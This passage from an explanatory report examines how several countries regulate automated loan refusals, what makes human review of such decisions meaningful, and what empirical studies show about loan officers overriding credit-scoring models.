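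The Act protects companies as well as individuals, so the plumber who borrows through a limited company would have the same right to respond as Ruth.

### South Korea's overlapping laws

Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has given people a right to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The company must then stop applying the decision or process it again with human intervention, unless it has a good reason not to. The right doesn't apply when the company relies on consent, a legal provision or a contract, including steps a person has requested before signing one. This exception usually covers loan applications, but the applicant can still ask for an explanation.

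For lending, the Credit Information Act is more relevant. An applicant can ask a financial company whether it used automated evaluation, what the result was and which main criteria and data it used. She can also submit information in her favour and ask the company to correct errors or recalculate the result. This would work for Ruth, but it has the same weakness as the Brazilian review, because the company can use the same model to recalculate.

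South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, classes loan screening and hiring as uses of "high-impact" AI. Businesses that provide such AI must notify users in advance, be prepared to explain its results as far as technically possible, and have people manage and supervise it. The government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Like the European AI Act, the law requires human oversight of the system but does not give refused applicants an appeal to the person overseeing it. The duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, so a bank that screens applicants with a system it bought might dispute that the duties apply to it.

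### Australia's disclosure rule

From 10 December 2026, Australia requires organisations to tell the public, through their privacy policies, what kinds of decisions computer programs make or substantially inform. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, published resources on the duty in September (*New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026). According to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), the duty ordinarily covers credit approvals and can apply even to a spreadsheet with formulas. It therefore covers far more software than the British safeguards do, but Ruth still wouldn't learn why a lender refused her or have anyone to ask.

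### What each country gives the applicant

The table shows the position of a consumer whose loan application software alone has refused.

| Country | Reasons | Chance to respond | Human reviewer | Power to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, specific to the decision under the draft guidance | Yes | Yes, on request | Expected by the draft guidance but not stated in the Act; the ombudsman can also order a remedy |
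| Brazil | Criteria and procedures, on request | Can request a review | Not required | A review can change the result, but software may carry it out |
| China | Explanation, on request | Can refuse a decision by software alone | Implied, not stated | Not stated |
| South Africa | Dominant reason, on request, and the underlying logic | Yes | Not required | Not stated |
| South Korea | Main criteria and data, on request | Yes, can submit favourable information | Generally not for loans | A new calculation can change the result |
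| Australia (new privacy rule only) | General description in the privacy policy | No | No | No |

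## When does a human review count as real?

Most laws that let a refused applicant request human review don't specify in detail what the reviewer has to do. Suppose Ruth asks her German lender to review its refusal. An employee opens her file, sees that the payment would take 21% of her income, and clicks "confirm" after 20 seconds. A person has looked at the case, but Ruth is no better off than if the software had answered her.

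### Authority and competence

The usual European test comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that under these guidelines human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise the decision counts as solely automated and Article 22 of the GDPR applies. A reviewer who steps in after a refusal must meet much the same standard under the guidelines, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds.

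A reviewer needs more than authority and competence to satisfy the test. Even if the employee who confirmed Ruth's refusal was a senior underwriter with full power to reverse it, a 20-second glance at one ratio is still only a symbolic review.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft by the Dutch data protection regulator, was meant to turn the test into practical advice. It drew on the guidelines, court decisions, scientific literature and the knowledge of the regulator's staff. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports the draft's position that reviewers need real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when a case warrants it. The regulator published the final version in July 2025, and its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), gives the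 assessment of a loan application as an example of algorithmic decision-making.

The final guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This requirement would help Ruth the most. A reviewer who only repeats the software's arithmetic, dividing €410 by €1,950, would not consider her two weeks of unpaid leave, which is the fact that matters.

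Some organisations told the Dutch authority that certain algorithms are virtually impossible for assessors to follow, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. A lender with such a model can still have someone assess an application from scratch. But that person probably can't tell the lender what the model got wrong, and will struggle to meet the British regulator's draft standard, which includes understanding the system's logic.

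### The Uber drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's human reviews were real. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which stopped them from earning money through its app. It told them the decisions were final, according to *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati.

Uber maintained that people had made these decisions. Its software flagged possible fraud, a specialised team investigated under internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The district court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports.

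The appeal court wanted evidence that the investigations were substantive. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that the investigating team worked in Krakow and that nobody at Uber heard the drivers' side. The court had no example of the team contacting a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then talking with the driver before deciding on the account. TaxiPoint reports that Uber also hadn't made the reviewers' qualifications clear, and quotes the court's finding that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

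Uber described a procedure in which two people had to agree, which sounds more careful than what many lenders offer. The district court relied on that description, but the appeal court asked what the reviewers had actually done. A lender that can show only that its process includes a human reviewer may not satisfy a court that asks the same question.

Uber failed to show that the team in Krakow did more than rubber-stamp cases, but the ruling doesn't prove that the team rubber-stamped every one. The case also concerned work, not credit, and courts in other countries don't have to follow it. Still, the missing evidence has clear equivalents in lending: who reviewed the refusal, what training they had, whether they heard from the applicant, and how often a review changed the result.

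The finding mattered because the court held that the drivers' right to an explanation covered only solely automated decisions. If it had accepted Uber's account of the reviews, the drivers would have lost that right. Instead, Uber had to tell them which factors it had considered and roughly how it had weighted them. In October 2023 Uber received a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Metikoš would prefer a right that also covers decisions in which an algorithm played a crucial supporting role. Companies would then gain less by claiming that a person had been involved.

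In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated account deactivations. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, attributes the fine to a complete absence of human intervention, so the case does little to clarify how thorough a review has to be. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

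### Five conditions for a real review

A real review depends on the reviewer's power, time, information, skill and independence. The European guidelines explicitly require power and skill, which they call authority and competence. The duty to consider the relevant data implies that the reviewer must have access to it. The need for time and independence is an inference, but a reviewer who lacks them can't make much use of power, information or skill.

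Power means that Ruth's reviewer can approve the loan without needing permission from someone who rarely grants it. A lender may give its staff authority to override any refusal but require a regional manager's signature each time. If the manager signs only one request in fifty, the manager holds the power, and the wrong person has reviewed Ruth's application.

The reviewer also needs enough time to read what Ruth sends. Suppose the lender expects 40 reviews in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes each. Reading three payslips, phoning the bus company and writing up the result takes 30 minutes, so a reviewer who does the job properly falls 18 minutes behind. Confirming the refusal takes one minute, so the target has much the same effect as an instruction to confirm refusals.

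The reviewer needs to see the income figure, its source, the period it covers, and the rule that caused the refusal. They must also be able to ask for more information, because the original file doesn't show that Ruth took unpaid leave. They need to be able to read a payslip, judge whether a drop in income is likely to last, and understand what the lender's software does and doesn't take into account.

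A reviewer is independent if they can disagree with the first decision without being penalized for it. It helps if someone else made that decision, and if the reviewer's manager isn't responsible for the model's results. A lender can arrange this within its own staff, though an outside body like Ireland's Credit Review Service can more easily be independent.

A reviewer who sees the model's answer and its reasons can find an incorrect income figure more quickly, but is also more likely to adopt the model's view of the applicant. The car lenders' analysts who don't see all the system's factors have the opposite problem, because they have less information for finding errors. A sensible compromise is to have the reviewer assess the application first and see the model's reasons afterwards.

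Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. A skilled underwriter with plenty of time to review Ruth's file can't help her if the lender's system doesn't allow reversals.

### Why reviewers agree with a wrong answer

A reviewer can meet most of these conditions and still follow the machine. Psychologists describe two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, they follow the machine's advice even though evidence in front of them contradicts it.

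Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by giving students a simulated flight task. All the students had reliable instruments, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events.

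Professional experience offers some protection against wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only about 46% of the time.

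Neither experiment involved loans. The students had no career at stake, and radiologists judge images, which are harder to check than a monthly income. A credit reviewer with Ruth's three payslips open might well do better. Still, the studies show that the presence of a person, even an expert, is poor evidence that anyone has checked the machine's answer.

Incentives can produce the same result in a reviewer with no automation bias. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 95% chance that Ruth will repay. If the reviewer approves her and she defaults, the lender loses money on a loan that a named employee approved against the system's advice. If the reviewer confirms the refusal, Ruth borrows from another lender to buy her pickup, and nobody learns that the refusal was wrong. So the reviewer faces a 5% chance of blame for approving Ruth and almost none for refusing her.

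The lender may earn a decent return on loans with a 5% risk of default, so it would want the reviewer to approve Ruth. But it has set up the review in a way that leads a cautious employee to refuse her. Germany's ban on tying reviewers' pay to approvals does not remove this fear of blame. A lender could reduce it by judging reviewers on how well they reasoned at the time, and by counting wrongly confirmed refusals as errors too.

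### What people in German lending described

The interview study by Züger and colleagues examines these conditions in actual lending, covering German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. It was published at FAccT 2025, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The researchers started with published literature, then held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research, consumer advocacy and other organisations. They then conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts, including bank employees, debt counsellors, lawyers, and representatives of SCHUFA and the financial supervisor BaFin.

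After each round the researchers revised a model of the lending process, showing who does what and which systems they use. From this they derived the influences on two groups, the advisers who deal with customers and the risk analysts who take the doubtful cases. Some influences come from outside, such as a shortage of skilled staff. Seven others concern the people themselves:

- contact with the customer, for advisers
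- freedom to decide, for risk analysts
- understanding of the scoring system
- incentives, such as what a bonus depends on
- how the bank treats errors
- experience
- how staff see their own profession

Another seven concern the technology: the data, the interface design, the supervision of the system, whether it uses fixed rules or statistical learning, how it hands off special cases, how complex the decision is, and how the bank handles the system's errors.

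Power, information, skill and independence all appear in some form. Time is missing from both lists, although workload, stress and fatigue come up in the study's review of earlier research. Time may be missing because German analysts have enough of it, or because nobody brought it up. The study can't show which explanation is right.

Its most worrying finding is that several people directly involved in lending overestimated what the software could do. A reviewer who believes that a red light reflects patterns learned from millions of loans will hesitate to dispute it, but would have much less reason to hesitate if they knew that a manager had picked a limit of 15%.

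The interviews also support the argument about blame. The researchers note that staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to override the system's recommendation, and that it matters whether a bank welcomes internal criticism of the system. A financial researcher told them about a lender that would reject even a consumer loan with good figures if the employee had a bad gut feeling, but no interviewee described a lender that would approve a loan with bad figures because the employee had a good feeling about it.

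Risk analysts seemed to have substantial freedom, almost as much as if they were assessing the finances from scratch, and staff could bypass the automated process for unusual cases. Most interviewees considered human expertise superior, though some thought the system was more objective. The researchers propose making "special case handling" a distinct job for people who work with such systems. They also recommend that banks appoint someone who understands the whole process and keeps explaining it to staff.

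The study shows what can influence a reviewer, but not how much. The researchers didn't measure whether analysts with more freedom made better decisions, or compare any bank with a fully automated one, and they describe some findings as tentative. A lender could use the two lists to look for weaknesses in its own reviews, but not to show that the reviews work.

### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

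Ben Green, who researches technology and public policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. His first objection is that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them, which is to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. People tend either to defer to the algorithm or to override it in the wrong cases.

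His second objection, which builds on the first, is that officials who believe a person will catch the errors may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable. The oversight then makes the flawed system seem legitimate without fixing it, and lets the agency and the software's supplier blame the person overseeing it. In lending, managers might keep a crude income rule because staff can "always override it", even though staff hardly ever see the refusals.

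Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to explain why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan and approve or reject it.

This remedy doesn't fit lending well, because voters don't approve a bank's scorecard. But a financial supervisor could demand similar evidence, and the Amsterdam court did something comparable when it refused to assume that Uber's human reviews were real.

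A more serious reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns people who look at the same case as the algorithm and try to outguess it. Ruth's reviewer doesn't have to do that, because Ruth has sent payslips that the software never had, and reading them takes ordinary competence. Green's objection is therefore strong against a rule that someone must approve every decision, but considerably weaker against a right of appeal that lets the applicant present new facts.

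There are reasons to involve a person other than correcting errors. According to Züger and colleagues, *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine roles that people can play in automated processes, including justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and taking over when the system fails. A reviewer who rarely finds a mistake might still perform some of these roles. But Crootof and her co-authors also criticise rules that put a person into a process without making clear what the person is for.

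In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but she argues that the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made fatal mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying and had returned control to them at a very difficult moment. Public attention still focused largely on pilot error.

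A credit analyst could end up in a similar position. Suppose a lender gives an analyst 200 recommendations a day to approve. If a regulator later finds that many of the refusals were unlawful, the lender can point out that the analyst approved each one. Züger and colleagues argue that people shouldn't have to accept liability for an outcome unless they have the means to influence it meaningfully.

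Elish's argument faces two good objections. The first is that operators do sometimes make avoidable mistakes, and an organisation where nobody is accountable would hardly be safer. Her argument survives this because it requires only that the pilots carried more of the blame than their control over events justified. The second is that the laws on notices and reviews in lending place their duties on the lender, so the analyst is less exposed than a pilot. That is true of fines and lawsuits, but it gives little protection against a bad appraisal or dismissal, which are the consequences an analyst is likely to think about when deciding whether to approve Ruth.

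Both arguments support giving reviewers more power and time, or less responsibility, but not removing them and changing nothing else. That would leave Ruth with the same faulty refusal and nobody to show her payslips to.

### Why an override rate proves little

A lender might publish its override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that its staff reverse, to show that its reviews are real. The rate is appealing because it is easy to calculate, but very different reviewers can have the same rate.

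Suppose a lender has 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong and 950 are sound. A reviewer reads all of them, catches 60% of the errors and mistakenly reverses 3% of the sound refusals. The result is about 58 overrides, of which 30 are correct and about 28 are incorrect. Now suppose another reviewer reverses 58 refusals without opening the files. Since 5% of the refusals are wrong, about three of these overrides will be right. Both reviewers have an override rate of just under 6%.

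| Reviewer | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of errors, reverses 3% of sound refusals | About 58 | 30 | About 28 | 20 |
| Reverses the same number at random | About 58 | About 3 | About 55 | About 47 |
| Catches 60% of errors, reverses 1% of sound refusals | About 40 | 30 | About 10 | 20 |
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The first reviewer is ten times as good as the second at finding mistaken refusals, but nearly half of the first reviewer's overrides are still wrong. Sound refusals outnumber mistaken ones by 19 to one, so overturning even a small share of them produces many bad approvals.

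Those approvals can be expensive. If the lender gains $2,000 from each correct override and loses $3,000 on each incorrect one, the first reviewer costs it about $25,000, before wages. The third reviewer, who catches the same 30 errors but reverses only 1% of the sound refusals, earns it about $31,000. A manager who looked only at override rates would see 6% for the first reviewer and 4% for the third, and might conclude that the third was less willing to challenge the system.

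An override rate of zero is more revealing, but only if there were mistakes to find. In this example, the reviewer who confirms everything has missed all 50 mistakes, but would have a perfect record if the model had refused nobody wrongly. The lender can't tell from loan repayments which is the case, so somebody has to re-decide a sample of the files, including ones the reviewer confirmed, without seeing the first decision.

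## Do human overrides make credit decisions better?

A lender can find out how good its own reviewers are by re-deciding a sample of files. Researchers have studied the question more generally, using the records of many thousands of loans. Some studies test whether a model makes better loans than a loan officer, and others test whether an officer who has the model's answer can improve on it. The first kind of study doesn't settle whether people should be able to override a model, because a model could outperform every officer at a bank and still make mistakes that those officers would catch.

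### Models against loan officers

Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) estimated in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* that a large car finance company's profit rose by roughly $1,000 a loan when it began to score applicants automatically. About half the gain came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering safer borrowers more generous loans. But a company that adopts scoring may change other practices at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the scores contributed.

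A randomised experiment avoids that problem. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and for a time ran it alongside its human underwriters. Each application was randomly assigned to the software or the underwriters, so both started with the same mix of applicants. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

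The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, or about 10% more in relative terms. The software's borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, although they paid interest rates 0.44 points higher.

Part of the explanation is that the underwriters wanted to win business. Dealers often send an application to several lenders, so an underwriter who offers a low rate is more likely to get the loan. The lender discouraged lending high-risk borrowers more than 125% of the car's value by requiring an exception and a higher rate. Just below that limit, underwriters could still make a risky borrower an attractive offer, and Jansen and colleagues found that they did. In that narrow range, the underwriters' borrowers had weaker credit scores, more debt and more bankruptcies than the software's, but paid lower rates. After three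 years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower, and the lender would have been better off without the loans its underwriters had won.

The underwriters also struggled with complicated cases. Among borrowers with both a low credit score and high debts relative to income, the software's profit advantage was 4.2 points, compared with 1.8 points among other borrowers. *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The lender had given its underwriters simplified guidelines for weighing an applicant's score, income and other risk factors. These guidelines may have worked least well when several factors conflicted.

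The experiment's profit figures are per loan, so they don't account for loans a lender may lose by charging more. Each application also went either to the software or to a person, so the experiment can't show what an underwriter would have added after seeing the software's answer.

Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found similar weaknesses at a Chinese lender to small businesses. Between 2011 and 2015, the lender had no scoring model. Its system randomly assigned borrowers to loan officers, who decided whether to lend and how much. Nearly all borrowers paid the same interest rate, about 24% to 25% a year.

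Liu trained a model on some of the lender's 30,000 loans and tested it on the rest. For each month, Liu kept the loan amounts that officers had approved but reassigned the largest to the borrowers with the lowest predicted risk. The lender's estimated profit rose by at least 38%. No borrower received the reassigned amounts, so the figure depends on an estimate of how borrowers would have repaid larger or smaller loans.

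The officers had all the recorded information the model used but ignored most of it. Liu identified 147 variables that helped to predict repayment, while each officer's decisions reflected only 25 to 56. The officers mostly weighed these one at a time and missed combinations, such as a level of education that mattered more in one industry than in another. They also overreacted to alarming figures, such as a sharp fall in cash flow. Such figures were more common among borrowers who defaulted (28.1%) than among those who repaid (15.8%), but the officers cut the loans of borrowers who had them by more than the risk justified.

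### What officers add to a model

The same Chinese officers were good at finding information that wasn't in the records. They could phone a borrower, or the borrower's relatives and colleagues, and did so for about half of the applications. To measure the value of this soft information, Liu built a separate model for each officer that used only the recorded data to predict how much the officer would approve. Liu attributed any difference between the predicted and approved amounts to soft information, although some of it was probably due to mood. These differences did predict which loans would be profitable. Alarming figures distorted how officers read the accounts, but they also led officers to look for more soft information, which resulted in some useful phone calls.

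*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested discretion directly in an experiment on trade credit, which a supplier gives when it delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The 428 suppliers in the experiment bought credit scores and recommended credit limits from Credit2B, a company whose model used data on millions of businesses. Many suppliers restricted how far their credit staff could depart from these recommendations.

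In November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers an on-screen slider that let staff raise or lower a customer's recommended limit. The instructions were to use it for their "expertise and private information". The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment. Suppliers with the slider began to depart further from the model's recommendations. They moved credit between customers, with a few large increases and many small cuts, but didn't lend more in total.

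These suppliers' customers later paid more promptly than the other group's, and their credit scores improved. But Costello and colleagues found that credit risk improved only for private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For publicly listed firms, and for private ones that used social media, extra discretion made no detectable difference. When several suppliers were competing for a customer, credit risk got worse but sales orders rose. A supplier may sensibly accept some late payment in return for a large order, but a bank has less reason to because it isn't selling the goods.

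The experiment is good evidence that discretion changed the results, but weaker evidence of why. *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, notes that suppliers departed most from the model for newer customers, about whom they should have had the least soft information. The slider may simply have drawn attention to credit limits that staff would otherwise have accepted without thinking. The researchers also had only three months of results. One of their two main measures of success was customers' later credit scores, which are an awkward test of whether people improved on the model because a model produces them.

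### When the officer has the last word

The best recent evidence on ordinary loans comes from *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). They studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that had brought back loan officers in 2023 after a period without them. The lender's model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. An officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

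The officers used this freedom heavily. The model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. They also lent more than the model recommended (about 162,000 yuan on average instead of 127,000), for longer terms and at lower interest rates (14.5% instead of 18.2%).

On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median change was a gain of 0.02%, and the officers added value in 52% of cases. The average is lower than the median because a few loans went very badly. Even after the researchers capped the most extreme results, the worst loan cost 27% of the amount lent, while the best gained only 11%. An officer who remembers typical cases could therefore believe that overrides are profitable.

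The study calculated the 0.5% loss by comparing each loan with the same loan on the model's recommended terms, even when the model had recommended refusing it. The figure therefore doesn't show the cost of overruling the model's refusals. For example, the model might recommend refusing a shopkeeper but suggest terms of 80,000 yuan for a year at 20%. An officer instead lends her 100,000 yuan for a year at 14%, and she repays it all. Leaving aside its own costs, the lender earns 14,000 yuan on a loan that the model would have turned down. The study compares this with the 16,000 yuan that the model's terms would have earned, and records a loss of 2% of the loan.

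The comparison can also understate the officer's mistake. If the shopkeeper never repays 30% of what she borrows, the officer's loan loses 30,000 yuan of principal. The model's smaller loan would have lost 24,000, so only the 6,000 difference counts against the officer, although refusing the loan would have lost nothing. The figures therefore mostly measure how well officers set the terms. Loan size alone accounted for 89% of what the terms and overrides could explain.

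Chen and colleagues tell us more about when officers do well or badly. The table shows their results converted into percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Officer notes that the family will support the borrower | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit involving the borrower | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| Officer writes long comments | 26.9% | +0.52 |
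| Officer notes the borrower's place in a supply chain | 2.4% | +0.51 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Officer's rate is no higher than the sales staff suggested | 17.3% | −0.94 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | 55.1% | −0.70 |
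| Officer knows little about the borrower's industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
| Last working hour on a Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
| Half-hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.24 |

The lawsuit notes show that a half-hour conversation can add useful facts. One officer wrote that the client had a case pending, "but he is the plaintiff". A model that treats any lawsuit as a bad sign might rate this man a worse risk, even though he was suing over money owed to him. The officer learned this plain fact by asking, as with Ruth's unpaid leave.

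Personal ties hurt officers' decisions more than any of the soft information helped. Officers may have been lenient with people from their home town or trusted them too readily. The researchers suspect that officers who accepted a low rate proposed by the sales staff were sometimes doing a colleague a favour. Sales targets also made decisions worse. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in their meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind made less profitable decisions.

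The evidence on fatigue is the weakest. When the researchers analysed all the circumstances together, the effects of busy hours and approaching dinnertime were no longer statistically significant, and the Friday effect was marginal. These conditions were not randomly assigned, so the loans approved late on a Friday may have been harder cases.

In mid-2024, the lender began giving the default rate on officers' past loans the same weight as the number of loans they approved when it assessed them. Long comments, family support and explanations of lawsuits then became more valuable, and the harm from favouritism linked to home-town ties was no longer detectable. But the officers did even worse than before when borrowers had other loans or came from unfamiliar industries, perhaps because they were trying to analyse cases that were too complicated for them.

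Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, found that loan quality at a large American credit union fell when busy officers relied on soft information about applicants. Such information helps only if the officer has time to work out what it means.

### The loans nobody made

Every study that judges reviewers by the loans they approved lacks repayment data on the applicants they refused. This gap is largest for high-side overrides, in which a reviewer refuses an applicant whose score was high enough for approval.

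| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Model would approve** | Repayment known | Repayment unknown (high-side override) |
| **Model would refuse** | Repayment known (low-side override) | Repayment unknown |

A lender can't tell from its repayment records whether an officer was right to refuse applicants, because those applicants never got loans. Suppose a model would approve 100 applicants, but an officer refuses 20 of them, and four of the 80 who get loans default. The records would be the same whether ten of the refused applicants would have defaulted, which would mean the officer is very good at spotting risk, or only one, which would mean the officer turned away 19 good customers.

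If a good loan earns $2,000 and a bad one loses $3,000, the officer with excellent judgment saved the lender $10,000, while the second officer cost it $35,000. The second officer may still get a bonus for a low default rate.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they saw only loans that officers had approved, so their results leave out good customers whom the model accepted but an officer turned away. The officers' true contribution could be better or worse than the study suggests.

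Researchers have found partial ways around the gap. In the car-loan experiment, random assignment gave the software and the underwriters applicants who were equally good on average, which made the comparison fair but couldn't identify which refusals were mistaken. Liu avoided the problem by reallocating loan amounts only among existing borrowers, and so learned little about the people the officers had refused. Trade credit is easier to study because suppliers usually adjust a limit instead of closing an account, so a customer whose limit they cut still has a payment record.

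Other researchers address this gap statistically. Cong's *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* uses a version of the Heckman correction, which models how a lender selects borrowers and adjusts the results for that selection. The correction depends on assumptions about the refused applicants that can be checked only by lending to some of them.

A lender could check whether the loans it refuses would have gone bad by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise turn down. Some of those loans would go bad, and the lender would also have to avoid giving people debts they couldn't afford, which European law forbids. For small loans to applicants just below the cut-off, the information might well be worth the losses. Without such a test, a manager who praises staff for stopping bad loans is mostly guessing that those loans would have gone bad.

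### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

An override can raise a lender's profit and still be unfair, because officers choose whom to help. The home-town ties in Zhejiang are a small example. Campbell and colleagues also list shared identity between officer and borrower among the biases likely to affect how officers interpret soft information. An applicant who has nothing in common with the officer may get a correct decision from the model and never know that someone else got a more favorable one through an override.

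*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Sabrina Howell and co-authors, 2024) examines the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans, so lenders had almost nothing to lose if a borrower failed to repay. Black-owned businesses nevertheless got their loans mainly from highly automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned businesses increased.

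The guarantee makes this study persuasive because a bank couldn't easily justify turning away Black owners as riskier. But for the same reason, the study provides little evidence about overriding a model of credit risk. Automation also made small loans cheaper to process and let banks reach customers further away, so the removal of prejudice explains only part of the change. Khoei (2026) cites this study and several others to support the view that automation improves lending, including by widening access and reducing bias. Automation can also introduce bias of its own, as on the American lending platform where women seemed to pay too much without realizing it.

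*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) argues that referring a model's uncertain cases to a person could harm the applicants this seems designed to protect. A model tends to be less certain about groups that are scarce in its training data. If the system hides its uncertain predictions, members of those groups wait longer and depend more on the prejudices of individual officers. Two people who are equally likely to repay could then go through different processes because lenders have had fewer customers like one of them. According to the paper, this could count as unlawful discrimination in Britain.

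They measure uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 when the estimated probability of default is 0% or 100% and 1 when it is 50%. If *p* is that probability, entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). A lender that referred every case scoring 0.8 or more would refer applicants with an estimated risk between about 24% and 76%.

In lending, entropy can understate the uncertainty about applicants with little credit history. When a model has almost no information about an applicant, it may estimate her risk of default as close to the average, say 5%. The entropy would be only about 0.29, so the system would treat the prediction as fairly certain. Lenders that want officers to review applicants with thin credit files would do better to refer them on that basis than to rely on entropy.

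Sargeant and colleagues prefer showing the officer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. They consider this safer under British equality law because all applicants keep the benefit of the model's assessment. But they accept that it may not improve decisions, since people often misread such warnings. They make a legal argument about a hypothetical credit model and didn't test the approach on loan officers.

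In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). This is the university's account of its own researcher's work, but it suggests that discretion need not widen the gaps between groups. How the lender asks officers to use their discretion probably matters a great deal.

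### When to expect an override to help

Car underwriters did worst on complex loans, while suppliers' discretion helped most with customers that were hard to assess. These findings seem to conflict, most likely because the cases were difficult in different ways. Software is better at weighing many recorded facts that interact, such as a borrower's low score and heavy debts. When few facts are on record, as with a private firm that has no public accounts, a supplier that deals with the firm may know some of the missing ones.

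An override is therefore most likely to help when a person has relevant information the model lacked or finds an error in the model's inputs. It also helps if someone can check the new information. Ruth's case easily meets these conditions, because her payslips prove her point and the reviewer gains nothing by believing her. The case of the German customer near retirement would meet them too, because the severance payment can be checked.

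An override is likely to cause harm when the officer weighs the same information differently from the model, especially if the applicant's finances are complicated. The risk grows if the officer needs another approval to meet a target, knows the applicant, or has no time to ask questions. If Ruth had sent no payslips and an analyst had approved her because she sounded responsible on the phone, the loan might have turned out just as well, but the lender would have had little reason to expect that.

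Some soft information is also becoming less useful. Cong finds that loan applications reveal less about the borrower when people write them with ChatGPT, probably because the applications start to sound alike. Lenders that respond by relying more on hard information misallocate less credit. An officer who used to learn from how an applicant explained a missed payment may now have to phone and ask.

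Officers may also know that conditions have changed before the change appears in the model's data. Khoei proposes that this protection against sudden shocks is one reason lenders keep human underwriters even though automation usually performs better.

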